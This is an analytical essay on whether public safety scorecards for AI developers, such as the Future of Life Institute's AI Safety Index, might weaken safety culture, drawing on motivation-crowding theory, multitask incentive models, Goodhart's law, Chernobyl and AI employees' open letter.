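# Can safety scorecards for AI developers crowd out safety culture?

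## What AI safety scorecards are and what safety culture means

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment in which an outside body grades or ranks AI developers on a fixed list of indicators. These developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train leading general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford University published an early scorecard, on transparency, in October 2023. By 2026 non-profit organisations were grading the same companies on their overall safety practices, and newspapers were reporting the grades.

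The publishers hope that a poor grade will shame a company into doing better. But research on motivation suggests that outside rewards, penalties or controls sometimes weaken people's desire to do something because they think it is right, which economists and psychologists call crowding out. The worry is that scorecards could improve the measured indicators while weakening safety culture, meaning the norms, habits and lines of authority that determine whether people in an organisation raise safety concerns and whether anyone listens and acts.

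No study has yet measured the effect of a scorecard on safety culture inside an AI company. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as surgery and schooling. How far that evidence applies to AI companies depends on what their graders measure and what safety culture is.

### Scorecards, benchmarks and compliance checklists

Public discussion tends to run together three instruments that work on a company in different ways.

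The best-known current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and it publishes a new edition about twice a year. The penalty for an F is bad publicity; the company pays no fine and can keep selling its models. In its two-page summary of the latest edition, the institute describes the purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

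A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models, whereas a scorecard rates the companies that develop them. AIR-Bench is one example of a benchmark, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts its results. Its builders collected the kinds of harm that government rules and companies' own policies forbid, wrote several thousand prompts asking for them, and scored each model on how often it refuses. Universities and non-profits issue most public AI safety benchmarks, and the number of them is growing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A model that does badly ranks low on a public leaderboard. Its developer can respond by training it further, which may take weeks and doesn't have to involve anyone outside one team.

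A compliance checklist is a list of required documents or steps that an assessor judges done or not done. Laws, codes of practice and companies' own policies all contain them. For example, SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. An assessor can check whether a developer has published one, and a breach can bring a fine. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review of its own framework about once a year. Under the framework, that review's focus is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

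In practice, a scorecard can include benchmarks and checklist items. Four of the nine indicators under "current harms" in the AI Safety Index are benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, including AIR-Bench. Several indicators under "information sharing" come close to checklist items, such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice. A developer can therefore raise its grade by changing how it works, improving a test score or signing a document. Engineers probably work on the benchmarks, while lawyers and policy staff handle the signature. This division matters for any claim about motivation because pressure from a scorecard is unlikely to crowd out the conscience of employees who never feel that pressure.

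### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose them mainly from a public ranking of model quality on 11 April 2026. They also considered continued investment and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten by then, but they kept it for one more round.

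The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Thirty-five of the indicators came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover serious incidents and military use. The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and consists mostly of public technical documentation, company policies, research papers, test results and press reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

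Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They worked from short descriptions of each letter. For governance, an A means "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels" and an F means "no credible accountability framework". The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade largely on a company's legal structure and another on its treatment of whistleblowers. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores for the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

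| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

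The step from 2.66 to a C+ takes some working out. The full report uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. That puts a B- at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3. Anthropic's 2.66 is much nearer to 2.7, so rounding to the nearest letter would have produced a B-. The institute evidently treats the values as floors: a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached, and Anthropic fell 0.04 short. All nine overall grades fit this rule. Z.ai's 0.88, for instance, is closer to a D (1.0) than to a D- (0.7), and the company still got a D-. The domain grades point the same way. The values of Anthropic's six domain letters average

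(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

which is lower than the 2.66 in the table, as one would expect if the institute had already rounded each domain down. The Future of Life Institute's web page gives only a coarser scale of whole letters, from which nobody could derive a C+ at all.

Because scores are rounded down, a small change near a boundary can change the letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. (One sentence in the full report gives it a C+, but the table gives it a C, which follows the rounding rule.) In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so the downgrade reflects a fall of 0.03 points. If four reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have prevented the downgrade by marking OpenAI one step higher in a single domain. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to have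 arisen this way, but a half-step change between editions is weak evidence of whether a company has become safer.

In the grade tables of both the two-page summary and the full report, the highest grade for existential safety is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. Yet the web page, the summary and the full report all include the statement that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, which wrongly suggests that at least one company got a C-.

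The indicator closest to safety culture is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of four in the governance domain. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so if a reviewer weighted the four indicators evenly, this one would count for 1/24 of the grade, or about 4 percent. Culture is also one of six headings within an indicator on risk governance, and with the same even weighting that heading would add less than 1 percent. Reviewers could give culture more weight. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also says that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it is hard to tell a badly run company from a secretive one using public evidence.

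The choice of reviewers and indicators has also drawn objections. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own safety controls. This complaint has some force for indicators such as protection against fine-tuning, since an open release gives up control by design. It does less to explain an F for governance, since a company can publish a whistleblowing policy however it releases its models.

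### Other scorecards and the main legal duties

The non-profit SaferAI grades only the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind its ratings, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a framework records what a company has committed to, and that the company may do more or less than that.

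Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, models and business practices. IBM got 95 points, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the mean was 41. The mean had dropped 17 points in a year, but the Stanford team had also rewritten the indicators and made several of them harder, so growing secrecy may not explain the whole drop. The index also doesn't measure safety, since a company could disclose everything about a reckless project and score well.

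Legal duties have grown up alongside the scorecards, and they mostly take the form of checklists. Three matter most for the large developers.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires each signatory to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still follow the law. Unusually for such a document, the code also covers culture. Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The examples include leaders who make safety a priority, staff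 who can challenge decisions, protection from retaliation and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, which is by far the easiest of these to check.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and release a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each major new model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

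New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework, have internal governance to carry it out, and provide risk summaries at release. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the state laws lists whistleblower protections for California and for a newer Illinois law, SB 315, but none for New York. The Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance. The institute's reviewers welcomed such laws but warned that they would achieve little if companies and regulators treated them as "box-ticking exercises".

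### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the disaster that summer, and its report brought the term into general use. The group initially put most of the blame on the operators, who had run the reactor at very low power and switched off protective systems.

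In 1992 the group revised its account after learning more about the reactor's design. The reactor was unstable at low power, and its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Engineers had seen this control rod effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designers told other plants about it and promised changes, but they did not make them, and the operating instructions contained no adequate warning. People apparently assumed that the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. The group concluded that safety culture had been deficient among designers, ministries and regulators as well as in the control room.

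The group's standard definition, from 1991, describes safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which establishes that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided safety culture into a framework that management is responsible for and the attitudes of staff at every level who work within it. It added that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

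Without the word "nuclear", the definition fits an AI developer reasonably well. In the Ignalina episode, someone noticed a hazard and reported it, and the report reached people with the authority to act, but it did not lead to adequate action. A safety culture is whatever makes people act adequately on such reports. It includes safety norms, the shared expectation among staff that they will act safely whether or not anyone checks. It also includes authority, since a conscientious engineer achieves little in a company where nobody can stop a launch.

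Compliance is different from safety culture, as Chernobyl also shows. In its 1992 revision, the advisory group found that some of the acts it had first listed as violations had broken no rule in force at the time. The operators had complied in those respects, but the reactor's rules did not reflect what its designers knew. An organisation can also have good rules that people are afraid to use. Staff at the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each out of ten. Meta's policy averaged 4.7, not far behind the highest average, Anthropic's 5.7. But when the reviewers assessed Meta's behaviour, they found its record "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

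A clean accident record is no substitute either. When accidents are rare, a careless organisation can go a long time without one. If each new model a company released had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the company would still have about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of making twenty safe releases in a row. Records also tend to count the wrong accidents. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling contractor Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, in part to mark seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The well blew out that evening, killing eleven people.

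AI developers are also hard to assess because outsiders see so few of their near misses. The Future of Life Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of its reviewers took this to mean that there was nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of incidents. The first reading seems safer, because staff who are too frightened to complain are as silent as staff who have no complaints. The institute's own description of good practice includes a more informative measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its published evidence on the nine companies' reporting culture contains no such survey and consists largely of dismissals, lawsuits and leaks.

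### Two imagined companies

The definition is easier to judge in a case where a developer's paperwork gives no indication of its culture. At each of two hypothetical developers, Harrow and Pell, an engineer discovers two days before a launch that the test for dangerous biological knowledge ran with the model's search tool switched off. The result probably understates what the model can do.

Harrow has a detailed safety framework, a senior risk officer, an anonymous hotline and an annual audit, and it files every report on time. Last year a colleague of the engineer delayed a launch over a similar doubt and lost her team soon afterwards. The engineer has to state on the release form whether Harrow has carried out the biological test. It has, so the engineer truthfully ticks the box, and Harrow releases the model.

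Pell has published no framework, has no whistleblowing policy, and did not answer the institute's survey. The engineer mentions the problem to the head of training over lunch. She postpones the launch, has the test repeated with the tool on, and explains the delay to the whole staff at the next meeting.

By the definition above, Harrow's safety culture has failed, even though the company complies fully and may have had no accidents, while Pell's has worked. A grader with only public evidence would conclude nearly the opposite. Harrow would do well on safety frameworks, risk assessment and information sharing, and its treatment of the engineer's colleague could lower its governance grade only if the story had reached a court or a newspaper. Pell would get Fs in most domains and rank next to Mistral at the bottom of the table.

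However, Pell's good outcome depended on one manager who happened to listen. If she leaves, or if the staff grows from sixty to three thousand, a concern raised over lunch will no longer reach anyone who can stop a launch. With no written threshold, two careful engineers could also disagree about whether a result is dangerous. Written procedures let an expectation persist among people who have never met. This is presumably why the nuclear advisers counted management's framework, as well as good attitudes, as part of safety culture. A grader who told Pell to write a safety framework would be giving it sound advice. But Harrow already has one, and a grader who works from documents would find little there to correct.

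## The argument that scorecards crowd out safety culture

A grader could do little to help Harrow, where people truthfully tick a box and release the model. The crowding-out argument is that grading can even make a company worse, by turning one like Pell, where people act on a problem because they think it matters, into one like Harrow. The argument has three premises.

1. Some people at AI developers act safely for reasons of their own, beyond what any measure requires.
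2. Being scored weakens those reasons.
3. The safety lost in this way exceeds the safety gained from the pressure of the score.

Therefore, scoring leaves developers less safe.

The main difficulty is comparing the loss with the gain. A scorecard could make a few engineers care less about safety and still do good overall, if it also pushed a careless company into testing its models for the first time. The balance probably differs between companies. The argument is most plausible for a developer whose staff already care a great deal about safety, and it has almost no force for one whose staff don't, because that company has little safety culture to crowd out.

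People's own reasons for being careful matter because no list of indicators covers everything. Harrow's release form, for example, had no question about the search tool. Bowles and Hwang (2007) argue more generally in *Social Preferences and Public Economics* that ethical norms often make possible good outcomes that incentives appealing only to self-interest could not achieve. People's reasons differ, though. One engineer may believe that a bad launch could kill people, another may take pride in careful work, and a third may want her colleagues' respect. A score could weaken one of these motives without affecting the others.

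### The case for grading anyway

Defenders of scorecards have a different view of what happens without measurement. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in an interview carried by the digital newsstand Magzter that unregulated AI companies are in a "race to the bottom" and lack incentives to put safety first. The review behind the institute's 2024 index raised a similar concern, that competition was encouraging companies to sidestep questions about risk.

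The 2026 edition supplies some evidence that companies' own assurances are unreliable and that someone outside has to check them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. The institute also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

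Public grades may also help staff who care about safety. An engineer who wants to postpone a launch has to argue with colleagues who can cite revenue and a release date. A grade gives her something to cite too, since a journalist may ask about the missing test and a competitor may already have run it. Graders sometimes also call for careful staff to have authority they lack. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a member of that group could take the recommendation straight to the board.

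This reply is strong for companies like Harrow, where people notice hazards and are afraid to act on them. Leaving Harrow ungraded would not help its engineer. When she found the search tool switched off, she could have cited the AI Safety Index's indicator on elicitation (how hard testers try to bring out everything a model can do). But a grade only helps her with hazards that someone has already listed, and it may not help much even then. The institute had graded all four companies at least once before it reported their retreat from the pause pledges, so the grades evidently weren't enough to make them keep those pledges.

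### From blood donation to a general theory

The idea that outside rewards can damage good motives entered economics through Richard Titmuss's *The Gift Relationship* (1970). Titmuss, a British social policy scholar, argued that paying blood donors would undermine the values that led people to give, and so could reduce the supply. *Motivation Crowding Theory*, a survey by Frey and Jegen (2000), describes this as a hunch for which Titmuss had no serious empirical evidence. The leading economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed the book and saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood.

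Psychologists were developing a similar idea at the same time, and neither group appears to have read the other's work. Edward Deci called a person intrinsically motivated when she "receives no apparent reward except the activity itself". He and others reported laboratory experiments in which rewards reduced people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed, though some psychologists disputed the finding. Deci was mainly concerned with enjoyment, and Titmuss with duty. Safety work at an AI developer seems closer to duty, although some engineers no doubt enjoy trying to break a model.

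In the 1990s, the economist Bruno Frey combined the two lines of work and extended the idea from rewards to any outside intervention, including rules backed by penalties. Without this extension, the theory would have little to do with scorecards, since a graded company receives no payment. Frey also allowed that an intervention could strengthen intrinsic motivation, an effect economists call crowding in. Defenders of scorecards can draw on this idea, because an engineer who feels supported by a public grade may care more about safety than she did before.

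Frey and Jegen express the balance between pressure and crowding out in a formula. A worker chooses her level of performance, P, by weighing its benefits to her, B, against its costs, C. Her employer then increases some outside intervention, E, such as a bonus or a threat. Her best level of performance changes by

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP).

B_PE is the change the intervention makes to her benefit from performing a little better, and C_PE is the change it makes to her cost of doing so. The denominator is always positive under their assumptions, so the sign of the numerator determines whether she performs better or worse. In standard economics, the intervention lowers the relative cost of performing (C_PE is negative) and doesn't change the benefit (B_PE is zero), so she performs better. With crowding out, B_PE is also negative. If the intervention lowers her cost of an extra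 unit of performance by 2 and her benefit from it by 3, the numerator is −3 + 2 = −1, and she performs worse than before.

The formula describes a single task, but a scorecard covers only some safety work. Pressure from the score can make up for weakened motivation only in the part it covers. Nothing offsets any weakening that spreads to the unmeasured part, so a company's indicators could improve while it became less safe. Whether the weakening does spread is a separate question. In Frey and Jegen's example, children whose parents pay them to mow the lawn may then refuse to do other chores for free. This suggests that it might, but engineers testing for biological weapons are in a very different situation from children doing chores.

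### How a score might weaken a norm

Frey and Jegen think the effect depends on how people perceive the intervention. Motivation rises if they find it supportive and falls if they find it controlling, because they then feel that the decision is no longer theirs and that nobody has noticed the care they were already taking. Their example of support is a patient who kept forgetting her blood pressure pills, despite her doctor's warnings, until a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best. The same scorecard could have either effect. A safety team that reads the reviewers' criticisms and decides what to fix may well find them useful, but a team whose director orders it to gain half a grade by December probably won't.

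Scoring can also signal distrust. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, point out that an incentive conveys information about whoever sets it, including their opinion of the people it targets. They describe how the Boston Fire Department ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and began docking the pay of anyone who took more than fifteen sick days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the number of sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the following year. Many of the firefighters were apparently angry, but it is hard to tell how much of their anger was about distrust and how much was about money.

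Unlike a fire commissioner, a scorecard's publisher is also an outsider, and an engineer has less reason to mind distrust from a non-profit than from her own manager. If distrust does harm an AI developer, the harm seems more likely to come after managers copy the scorecard's indicators into performance reviews.

A score may also turn a duty into something with a price. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. When Friday meetings ran late, staff came back on Saturday morning and nobody complained, because they and their work were important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. A more ordinary explanation is that overtime pay made the meetings expensive for whoever called them. Still, the worry applies easily to scorecards. Once executives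 know what a C costs the company, they can ask whether a B is worth the extra money. Fines encourage that calculation even more directly, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the revenue of a leading developer.

The fourth mechanism is that rewards make it harder for observers to tell why someone does good. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole assume that people do good partly from conviction, partly for material reward and partly for reputation. Someone who does a lot of good without a reward evidently believes in it, but once a reward is available, she may simply want the reward, so her good deeds earn her less credit.

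In the simplest version of the model, conviction and the desire for reward are unrelated, and people vary as much in one as in the other. The credit for each extra unit of good work is then proportional to 1/(1 + y²), where y is the size of the reward. It falls from 1 with no reward to 1/2 when y is 1 and 1/5 when y is 2. An example with invented numbers shows how this can backfire. Suppose the average person contributes 4 units from conviction, y units for the reward and, for reputation, 6 units multiplied by the credit. The total is 10 with no reward, 8 when y is 1 and 7.2 when y is 2. The reward has to reach about 6 before people contribute as much as they did with no reward. Ariely, Bracha and Meier, in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, report an experiment in which payment weakened the wish to be seen doing good.

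In this model, people keep their convictions and lose only the credit for them. However, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the audience judging a person's motives can be the person herself. People forget their exact motives and judge their own character by what they remember doing. An engineer who ran extra tests in a year when the tests also raised the company's grade may later be unsure whether she ran them out of conscience.

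An AI safety scorecard offers publicity but no money, and the model's result is milder for publicity than for money. More publicity makes good deeds more visible, but it also makes observers suspect that people do them for show. When publicity is already heavy, its benefit grows only with its cube root, so doubling the effect takes eight times as much publicity. In the case Bénabou and Tirole solve, though, extra publicity never reduces the total amount of good that people do. An argument that a purely reputational scorecard makes a company less safe therefore has to rest on one of the other mechanisms, or on evidence that the grade brings financial rewards, for instance because managers tie bonuses to it.

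In the model, the effect of an incentive also depends on how common the behaviour is. Most people avoid crimes anyway, and those who commit them look bad. Legal penalties for such acts add to the social pressure against them, which makes the penalties more effective. Rewards for heroic acts, which few people perform, lose some of their effect because the acts become less of a distinction. By analogy, a penalty for hiding a dangerous test result might strengthen the norm against hiding one, while a reward for staff who risk their careers to stop a launch might achieve less than its designers hoped. Both analogies are loose, because the model concerns individuals and the AI Safety Index grades companies. An OpenAI engineer's personal reputation changes very little when the company moves from a C+ to a C.

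Crowding out may also happen slowly, through learning. One mechanism Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe is that incentives affect how people acquire new preferences. A graduate who joins a developer after scoring has begun might learn from her colleagues that safety consists of the 37 items in the index. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also note that people often react to the presence of an incentive, whatever its size, so a scorecard could have an effect even if it carries no fine.

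### Effort substitution, gaming and ritual compliance

Frey and Jegen retell Deci's story of a perfectionist child in a violin class. After she began to receive gold stars for the time she spent practising, she stopped trying difficult new pieces and played easy ones she already knew. Frey and Jegen treat this as a case of damaged motivation, and perhaps it was, but a child who loved difficult music as much as ever and also wanted the stars might have done the same.

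The second explanation is effort substitution, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the standard model of it. A worker divides her time between two tasks, and the burden on her depends only on the total. Her employer can measure only one of them. If he pays for the measured task, an hour on it earns her more than an hour on the other, so she shifts her time to it. In the extreme case, she abandons the unmeasured task. Their leading example is teaching, where bonuses for test scores could draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

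The best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose customer wants the work done on time, which is easy to measure, and with attention to detail, which isn't. They assume that work done with no attention to detail is worthless to the customer, and that people will do some work without any incentive and divide it as the customer prefers. So the contractor has some motivation of his own, and the bonus does harm without weakening it. Applied to AI developers, the model implies that a scorecard could reduce unmeasured safety work even if every engineer cared as much as before.

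That result depends on the two tasks competing for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing one task makes the other easier. This could well be true of some safety work. A team that builds a thorough test for biological knowledge will learn a lot about how its model behaves, and it may notice hazards that no indicator covers. Writing a longer policy document for the graders probably has no such benefit.

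In their model, one remedy is to give the measured tasks to one person and the unmeasured tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. This works only if the problem is effort substitution. If scoring had weakened the engineers' own reasons for taking care, moving the paperwork to another department would not restore those reasons, and adding indicators for the neglected work might weaken them further.

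Gaming is different again, because the number rises without the improvement it is supposed to show. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to statewide test questions to raise her own rating. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse the kinds of prompts used in a benchmark while it still answered the same requests when they were worded differently. People who game a measure may never have cared about its purpose, or they may care a great deal and think the measure is stupid.

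The usual warning about gaming is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. The law covers more than gaming, because a measure can also be misleading when everyone is honest.

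Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the law doesn't always imply harm. They treat a measure as the sum of the real goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal when one selects for higher and higher scores. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, the goal accounts for about 80 percent of the amount by which a very high score exceeds the average. Differences among the top scorers still become less informative about the goal. They call this the benign case. In the strong case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme success and tend to occur where the goal is poorly met, so the highest scores go with the worst performance. Nobody knows which case describes AI safety benchmarks, but a developer that can train directly on a benchmark's style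 of question can easily produce large errors, which is a reason to worry about the strong case.

Ritual compliance means carrying out required procedures without regard to whether they reduce risk. The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's controls, and organisations then put their effort into having controls that auditors can check. This can happen without anyone lying, and an annual auditor would have found Harrow's release form in order.

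Crowding out can lead to ritual compliance, in which people keep filling in the forms after they have stopped caring about safety. A company whose staff never cared will produce the same forms, so readers can't tell from completed checklists whether staff lost a safety norm or never had one.

### Telling crowding out from effort substitution

Crowding out is hard to separate from effort substitution, as an invented example shows. Before scoring begins, each member of a safety team spends 10 hours a week on safety work that the scorecard will measure and 10 hours on safety work that it won't.

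In the crowding-out case, the score weakens the team's norms by a fifth, so each person would give only 8 hours to each kind of work without pressure from the score. That pressure adds 4 hours of measured work, bringing the totals to 12 hours measured and 8 unmeasured. In the effort-substitution case, everyone cares as much as before but moves 2 hours from unmeasured to measured work, which also results in 12 and 8. The publisher later withdraws the scorecard, and the pressure disappears.

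| Hours per week (measured / unmeasured) | Before scoring | During scoring | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | 10 / 10 | 12 / 8 | 8 / 8 |
| Effort substitution | 10 / 10 | 12 / 8 | 10 / 10 |

While scoring continues, a researcher with perfect records of everyone's hours could not tell the two cases apart. After scoring ends, the crowded-out team does 16 hours of safety work a week, a fifth less than before scoring began, while the other team returns to 20.

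A researcher who began collecting data during scoring could easily misread this. She would see measured work fall after withdrawal in both cases, from 12 hours to 8 or from 12 to 10, and might conclude that the scorecard had been doing good. To tell the cases apart, she would need data on unmeasured work, which recovers under effort substitution and stays low under crowding out, but that work is the least likely to have been recorded.

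Total hours stayed at 20, so whether scoring made the team less safe while it lasted depends on how much harm each hour of work prevented. If an hour of unmeasured work prevents as much harm as an hour of measured work, safety is unchanged. If it prevents one and a half times as much, the team has gained 2 units of safety and lost 3. Gaming would make the result worse. If 3 of the 12 measured hours went into coaching the model for a benchmark, only 9 hours of real work on measured tasks would remain, fewer than before scoring began.

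Withdrawing the scorecard is also an imperfect test of crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish incentives that permanently change people's preferences from incentives that change which preferences people act on in a particular situation. In the second case, the team's norms might recover as soon as the scorecard disappeared, and the hours would return to 10 and 10 even though crowding out had occurred. A full recovery therefore rules out only lasting crowding out. A lasting fall is better evidence, but it could have other causes, such as a manager cutting the safety budget when the publicity stopped.

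These difficulties limit what can be learned from surgery, hospitals and schools. If a study finds that unmeasured work was worse under a scoring system, that may be enough to conclude that scoring did harm, but it doesn't show that anyone came to care less. To show that, a researcher needs to see what people do once the incentive is gone, or ask them about their motives before and after, and preferably compare them with similar people who weren't scored. All of this is fairly easy to arrange in an experiment, but the stakes are usually small and the time short. Real scorecards have much higher stakes, but studies of them rarely include a period when the scoring stops.

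## Whether AI developers have safety norms to lose

The crowding-out argument starts from the premise that some people at AI developers act safely for reasons of their own. Outsiders can't easily test this premise because it concerns what people do when nobody is checking. Expressing concern about safety is weak evidence because it can be good publicity for the industry. The most useful evidence is conduct that involves some risk or sacrifice. An employee might risk her job to raise a concern. A company might delay a release when no regulator or journalist is pressing it to, or publish a bad test result nobody had asked about.

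A norm is a shared expectation, so one engineer's bravery doesn't establish a safety norm unless her colleagues expect the same of each other.

### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let the whole industry slow down if it ever had to. A copy of the signatory list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

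Signing took little courage for most signatories. They didn't ask any company to slow down now, and they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement almost at once. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the list, kept their names off the public version. Some may have feared their employers, and others may dislike publicity.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's rough calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of staff who had signed the letter by that evening.

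| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high for Google DeepMind. The headcount appears to cover DeepMind alone, while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of Google. All three headcounts include recruiters, sales staff and others who may have no view on the subject.

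These percentages are not a substitute for a staff survey. People signed because the statement reached them and they agreed with it, and nobody recorded who saw it and declined. An anonymous survey with a known response rate would be much better evidence, particularly if it covered what staff do about a safety concern as well as what they believe.

Signatories left 70 comments, and some are stronger evidence of safety norms than the signatures because the commenters criticised their own industry or employer by name. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that AI labs seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic described pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. They evidently hold a standard that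 they think their industry is failing to meet.

### Resignations and open dissent

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to build more powerful AI. His own letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council in October alongside representatives of large AI companies.

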